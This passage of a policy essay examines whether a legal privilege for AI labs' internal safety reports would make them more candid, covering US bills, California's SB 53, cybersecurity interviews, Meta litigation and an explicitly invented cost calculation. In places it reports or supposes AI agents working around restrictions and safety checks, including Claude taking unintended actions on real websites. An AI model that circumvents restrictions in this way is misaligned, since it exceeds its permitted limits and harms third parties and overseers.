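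### The FRONTIER Act and the December bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte of California and a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July, relies much more on publication. Large developers would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they were following their own safety frameworks. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed verification organisation. That organisation would assess at least every six months whether the developer's precautions were adequate, and list any failures. Developers would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit or assessment within 30 days.

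A developer could redact an assessment to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. Fear of a lawsuit would not be a permitted reason, though a developer might stretch "risk-prevention mechanisms" to cover an embarrassing finding about a safeguard. The developer would have to describe and justify its redactions and keep the full version for at least five years. A plaintiff's lawyer could therefore see roughly what was missing and ask for it, knowing the developer still had it.

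Under the bill, assessment material that reaches the Commerce Department would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. The bill would not stop plaintiffs from obtaining that material from the developer or using it as evidence. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to Commerce within 72 hours through a confidential channel. State attorneys general could choose to receive those reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

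The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, a co-sponsor, has since revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws.

In early December, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports. Their earlier announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but no limit on using the reports in court. According to Transformer, the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third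 parties. That would give plaintiffs more reason to seek internal safety documents and labs more reason to want them protected.

The next day, Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act. Transformer reports that the act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A lab applying for approval would presumably have to show the government some of its evaluation results, so the question of who else could use those results would arise before any incident.

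### Confidentiality under California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts both kinds of report from the California Public Records Act. The office can still share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

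None of this protects a lab in court. A public-records exemption limits what the government must release on request. The patient would request the report from the lab through discovery, which the reporting section does not restrict. A judge might order her lawyers to keep the report confidential, but they could still use it to prove their case.

SB 53 could also weaken the protection in Moran's bill. If a lab wrote one timeline of an incident for both California and the Commerce Department, the federal bar might not cover the timeline because it would have two purposes. But California can accept compliance with a federal reporting law if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. If California accepted compliance with Moran's bill, a lab could avoid this problem by filing only the federal report.

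### Proposals from outside legislatures

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a voluntary national hub for reporting AI incidents, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. People could report in confidence, and only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. Confidentiality would help a whistleblower afraid of exposure, but a lab that feared a lawsuit would also need to know whether a plaintiff could obtain its report.

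Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. They urge lawmakers to decide in advance whether courts can order the disclosure of incident reports and what liability comes with reporting, but they do not recommend a particular rule. They cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery. Physicians' actual behavior may differ from their survey answers.

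They also found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because these goals call for different rules. Aviation handles this by separating the roles. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and removes names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally cannot use these reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 US railways joined, despite the legal protection it offered.

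### Privileges, immunities and safe harbours

SB 3444, an Illinois bill, proposes immunity for AI developers. An immunity stops the claim itself, while a privilege leaves the defendant liable if the plaintiff can prove the claim in some other way. If the lab in the prescription case had a privilege for its evaluation report, the patient could still win with the agent's logs and her medical records, but if it had complete immunity, she would lose even if she had every memo.

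The FRONTIER Act would give immunity to the verification organisations that assess the largest labs. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A plaintiff could still sue the developer under ordinary law, and the immunity clause would not stop them from demanding the verifier's papers for that case.

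The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a policy blueprint, argues that the blueprint's other obligations would get their force from developers' liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor." Immunity would remove that liability, while a privilege would weaken it only to the extent that plaintiffs depend on the protected documents.

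A safe harbour protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed one for outside researchers who study generative AI platforms. Such a rule could stop a company from suing a researcher who tests its model in good faith but without permission. It would make more safety findings public, whereas a privilege for the company's own tests would keep findings from people suing the company.

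### The choices in drafting a statute

The existing rules and proposals differ on whether they protect facts, whether they bind regulators, and what a company must do to qualify.

| Rule | Are facts protected? | Does it bind regulators? | What must the company do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critical analysis privilege | Usually not | No | Keep the review confidential |
| Patient safety act | Yes in the analysis, no in original records | Generally yes | Send the analysis to a listed organisation |
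| Fair-lending self-test | Yes, if the test created them | Yes | Correct likely violations |
| CIRCIA and Moran's bill | Yes in the report, no in other records | Yes, with exceptions | File the report |
| SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act | No protection in court | No | Not applicable |

Deciding whether to protect facts is harder for AI than for medicine. A hospital keeps medical records to treat people, so those records exist whether or not anyone reviews a death. Much of the data about an AI model exists only because the lab chose to test it. If a statute protected data created by a test, as the fair-lending privilege does, the lab could withhold how often its agent worked around blocked actions, which may be the patient's best evidence. If the statute protected only opinions, the lab would have to hand over that figure, and a lab worried about lawsuits might not measure it.

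Protecting reports only from private plaintiffs would let regulators act on what they learn, but a lab that fears fines or an order to withdraw its model would still have a reason to write guardedly. Protecting reports from regulators as well would remove that reason, but an agency might then know about a danger and be unable to do much about it. Moran's bill tries to avoid this with its exception for preventing harm. Lawmakers could instead have the reports sent to an agency with no enforcement powers, as in aviation, but another agency would then have to find out about violations some other way.

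A corrective-action condition, like the one in fair-lending law, would deny protection to a lab that found a serious problem and ignored it, which is the lab whose documents a plaintiff most needs. But someone would have to decide what counts as correcting an AI model. If a lab retrained an agent so that it worked around safety checks half as often, a court might not accept that as enough, and an engineer writing the first memo about the problem could not know what the court would later decide. Making protection depend on filing a report is more predictable, but a lab could then file the report without fixing the problem.

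Lawmakers would also have to decide what exceptions to make to the protection. The patient safety act allows some disclosure in criminal cases, and a lender that relies on a self-test in court cannot withhold it from the other side. Moran's bill has no criminal exception, so prosecutors could not use a lab's report against the lab even if the report described a crime. The bill would also let a lab defend itself with its engineers' version of a favourable analysis while excluding a less favourable account that it had given the government.

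## Would a privilege make labs record risks more candidly?

A privilege would probably lead some labs to write more frankly about past incidents. There is less reason to think it would change how they report pre-release tests.

The argument for a privilege depends on three claims: that the risk of lawsuits makes people write less candidly, that a privilege would reverse this, and that the added candour would improve safety more than the lost evidence would have. In *Bredice*, Judge Corcoran treated these as one claim. The evidence that lawsuits distort records is fairly good, but the evidence that a privilege would help is thin, and nobody seems to have measured the net effect on safety.

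### Do lawsuits make records less candid?

Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026. In the first, a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on the company for misleading the public about child sexual exploitation on its platforms (Batt, *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*, 2026). Days later, a Los Angeles jury found both Meta and Google's YouTube liable for designs that contributed to a user's mental health problems. It awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages (Stanford Law School, *Architectural Negligence*, 2026).

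The Los Angeles case was the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach a verdict, and both companies said they would appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026). In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, bringing the total in the state to $942 million, as Gil (2026) reported in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*.

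Meta's own research helped the plaintiffs. In *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026), Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, says the company's internal findings seemed to contradict its public image. Vanian warns that AI companies may learn the wrong lesson. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid researchers to study how AI affects its users and publish their findings, and must now consider whether funding that work or suppressing it is in their interest.

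Meta's history supports only part of this prediction. Meta began restricting its research teams after an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal documents in 2021, years before either verdict. In August 2026, a senior Meta data analyst also cited the leak as a reason for secrecy, telling a Tennessee jury it had shown him that published research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). A privilege would keep research from plaintiffs, but it would not stop an employee from giving it to a newspaper. If labs are mainly afraid of leaks and bad publicity, a privilege will not reassure them much.

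The District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta provides more direct evidence. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams described four internal documents from 2022 and 2023. In two of them, Meta researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed the company knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. A third discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation researchers had planned to give executives.

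Meta claimed attorney-client privilege, but Williams rejected the claim under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause that Meta had done this, but said she was not being asked to decide whether it had. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to intervene, holding that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error," as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) summarised it. That is a demanding standard, so the court did not necessarily agree with her.

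Federal judges have taken a more favourable view of Meta in related litigation. In January 2026, one ruled that Meta had not tried to destroy evidence by editing internal documents. He let Meta keep some communications confidential if it produced complete versions of the documents (Yuan, 2026, *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case*). In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang held that messages in which lawyers urged changes to a slide deck were privileged, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*).

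The judges disagreed about whether the advice was improper, but for candour it matters more that lawyers gave it at all. Williams noted that Meta did not dispute the accuracy of the researchers' messages. However, Meta was already facing a large group of lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. An engineer testing an unreleased AI model usually faces only the possibility of a lawsuit, which may affect candour much less.

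### The cybersecurity interviews

The best evidence on how lawyers change safety records comes from companies that hackers have attacked. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 people: 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance, and five others, including regulators. They first set out to study how insurers influence investigations, but lawyers proved so central that the researchers added a second round of interviews, 23 of them with lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues reported on much the same interviews for a legal audience, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

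None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because the report would have to "document all the screw ups." If no report exists, the company has nothing to hand over to a plaintiff and doesn't need a judge to uphold a privilege claim.

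When investigators did write reports, lawyers edited them. One lawyer told investigators not to use adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to describe a server as vulnerable. Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations, because if an investigator suggests nine fixes and the company makes only three, a plaintiff hurt in the next attack can point to the other six.

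The worst incidents may therefore leave the least detailed records. Several lawyers said they were less likely to ask for a report if the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, and more likely to ask if the company had done well. Investigators said the lack of a report also made repairs harder. A company's technical staff may change during a long repair, and managers are less likely to pay for a fix if no outside expert has recommended it in writing. Many of the lawyers disagreed, saying they could pass on the advice orally or summarise it in a legal memo.

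By contrast, most of the people interviewed thought fear of disclosure had little effect on whether companies tested their security before an attack, even though courts rarely protect those tests. The benefit of finding a weakness far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would later use the report. This fits the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Dowling* that companies will carry on with routine safety reviews even without a privilege. But lawyers softened some of the language in the reports. One received an assessment full of red warnings, called it "a plaintiff's dream," and told the security firm to leave it as a draft.

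For an AI lab, this suggests that lawsuits would distort a root-cause analysis more than an evaluation report. The comparison is imperfect because outside investigators depend on a few law firms for future work, and so have a strong reason to please them. A lab's engineers usually work for the lab and need its records to fix their own model.

Woods and colleagues did not track how many people declined to be interviewed or measure whether companies without written reports suffered more attacks afterwards. They warn that people have an interest in not blaming their own profession. Investigators also have an interest in selling reports. Still, it is hard to see why lawyers would say they discourage reports if they didn't.

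### Incident reports that labs publish anyway

AI labs publish some unflattering accounts of their failures without any privilege. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

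Anthropic investigated these incidents and published the results, so the fear of lawsuits does not stop all candid review. The strongest version of Corcoran's argument, that honest reviews require secrecy, is therefore wrong for at least this lab.

A defender of the privilege can correctly reply that Anthropic chose what to include in its published account, so readers cannot see whether an engineer toned down a draft or avoided putting a suspicion in writing. These incidents also caused little harm, and a lab might be much less open if its model had killed someone and the family had hired a lawyer. But defenders cannot use unwritten observations as evidence that lawsuits make labs less candid either, unless someone finds another way to detect them, such as confidential interviews.

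### Would a privilege restore candour?

A privilege may not lead people to write more about risks, even if lawsuits now deter them, because they may still fear their boss, regulators, customers or the press. Wei and Heim found that few railways joined a confidential reporting programme that offered legal protection.

After the *Capital One* ruling in 2020, lawyers had less confidence that a court would protect a report on a breach from disclosure. One lawyer in the cybersecurity interviews said that investigators had produced written reports in about 75 percent of his cases before the ruling, and that more than 75 percent now had none. Other lawyers described similar changes. If the loss of confidence reduced written reports, restoring it might bring some back.

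But these are lawyers' recollections, with no comparison group. Ransomware attacks were also becoming more common, and insurers were sending more work to law firms that routinely discouraged reports. Schwarcz and colleagues note that few breaches lead to lawsuits, and suspect that some lawyers exaggerate the danger because it keeps them in charge of investigations. A new privilege might not change the advice of lawyers who benefit from being cautious.

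Attorney-client privilege can make records worse, because companies withhold documents from their own engineers to preserve it. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose a privilege that would apply automatically after a cyberattack, whether or not a lawyer was involved. It would cover discussions among a company's own technical staff, and the company would not lose it by sharing a report with insurers, regulators or business partners. The proposal excludes security reviews done before the attack, because Schwarcz and colleagues found too little evidence that fear of disclosure harms those reviews.

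Comparisons between states are less encouraging. Nearly every state protects hospital peer review, but some laws are much stronger than others. In *State Medical Peer Review* (1999), Susan Scheutzow compared the strength of these laws with how often hospitals reported disciplinary actions against doctors to a national database. She found no sign that stronger protection led to more reports.

This is indirect evidence against the privilege. Hospitals had to report only serious action, such as suspending a doctor for more than 30 days. A frank meeting that persuades a surgeon to change a technique would not appear in the database, and a hospital could avoid a report by choosing a shorter suspension. States also differ in many other ways. Almost all of them had some protection, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen with none.

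State environmental audit laws allow a better comparison, because only some states passed them. Beginning with Oregon in 1993, a number of states gave companies a privilege for voluntary environmental audits, and some also reduced the penalties for violations that companies found and disclosed. *State Environmental Audit Laws and Policies* (1998), a National Conference of State Legislatures report based on a survey of manufacturing plants, found no significant difference in auditing between states with these laws and states without them.

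That result suggests that companies had enough other reasons to audit, but it does not show whether the audits were candid. A company might inspect its plants every year with or without a privilege, but describe a leak plainly only if a privilege keeps the report secret. Companies may also have doubted that a state privilege would protect them from federal regulators, who opposed these laws.

Neither study measured what people wrote. A better study would compare internal reports on similar incidents before and after a change in the law, and check them against logs or other records that their writers could not edit. AI labs keep detailed logs of what their models do, so researchers could do this if labs gave them access. For now, it seems reasonable to expect a reliable privilege to increase written analysis after serious incidents, but not to assume that the effect would be large.

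### Would the candour be worth the lost evidence?

Critics of the hospital privilege have long doubted that it gives the public anything in return for the evidence it hides. In *The Peer Review Privilege* (1984), Goldberg argued that no sound policy supported it. Hospitals already had to review their doctors to keep their accreditation, so they could not stop even if plaintiffs obtained the minutes. A lab that must test its models to comply with the law or win customers is in a similar position. A legal duty can ensure that a review happens, but it is much harder to require people to be honest in it.

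Lawsuits can also improve safety by uncovering problems that an organisation has missed. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed more than 400 people who worked on risk, claims and quality in American hospitals, and interviewed others at length. Most said their hospitals used information from malpractice claims to make care safer. A patient may complain about an error that no staff reported, and depositions and expert reviews can show how the error happened.

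Schwartz's respondents described their own work, and she did not test whether their patients suffered fewer injuries. Most of their hospitals also had a peer-review privilege. Her findings therefore show that hospitals can learn from lawsuits while keeping some reviews secret, but not that they would learn more without the privilege. The findings also undermine the idea that litigation only suppresses information. If a privilege led injured people to drop their claims, a lab could lose a source of information about its own product.

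The injured people would lose more. In the prescription case, the patient would probably need the evaluation report or the staff chat to prove that the lab knew about the danger before releasing the agent.

To address this problem, Schwarcz and colleagues would also require companies to collect and disclose standard evidence about an attack, such as server logs and copies of disks. A plaintiff could then hire an expert to work out what happened. For AI, the equivalent might be a record of an agent's actions and the model version it ran. Such records would help the patient prove what the agent did, but not what the lab's staff believed before release. The proposal avoids some of this difficulty by leaving earlier reviews open to discovery.

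### An illustrative calculation

A privilege could lead a lab to record more risks but fix fewer. The figures below are invented to show how.

Suppose an AI agent has 100 serious flaws, and staff record 60 of them without a privilege and 80 with one. Each flaw that stays in the product has a 5 percent chance of injuring someone who then sues for $20 million. Half of the recorded flaws would cost $200,000 each to fix, and the other half $400,000 each. The lab fixes a flaw only if the fix costs less than the damages it expects to pay.

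Without a privilege, a plaintiff who obtains the lab's records has a 60 percent chance of winning. The expected cost of leaving a recorded flaw in place is 5 percent × 60 percent × $20 million, or $600,000, so the lab fixes all 60 flaws. The table compares this with two cases in which a privilege makes it harder for the plaintiff to win.

| | No privilege | Privilege, large loss of evidence | Privilege, small loss of evidence |
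|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Plaintiff's chance of winning | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Expected cost of leaving a flaw | $600,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Flaws fixed | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Flaws left in the product | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Expected injuries | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If the plaintiff's chance of winning falls to 30 percent, the lab records 20 more flaws but fixes 20 fewer, because the expensive repairs are no longer worth making. Injuries rise from two to three, and each injured person is less likely to receive compensation. If the chance falls only to 45 percent, the lab still fixes everything it records, and injuries fall to one.

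Under these assumptions, the privilege improves safety if the plaintiff's chance of winning stays above 40 percent. A privilege is therefore more attractive if plaintiffs can prove their cases without the protected document, and much less attractive if that document is their main evidence.

Real labs also fix flaws to keep customers, protect their reputations and avoid hurting people. If those reasons were worth more than $100,000 per flaw, the lab in the example would make all 80 repairs even after a large loss of evidence. The more someone trusts labs to act on what they find, the more willing they should be to give labs a privilege. If labs mostly respond to legal pressure, a privilege could lead them to write more honest memos about problems they then leave alone.
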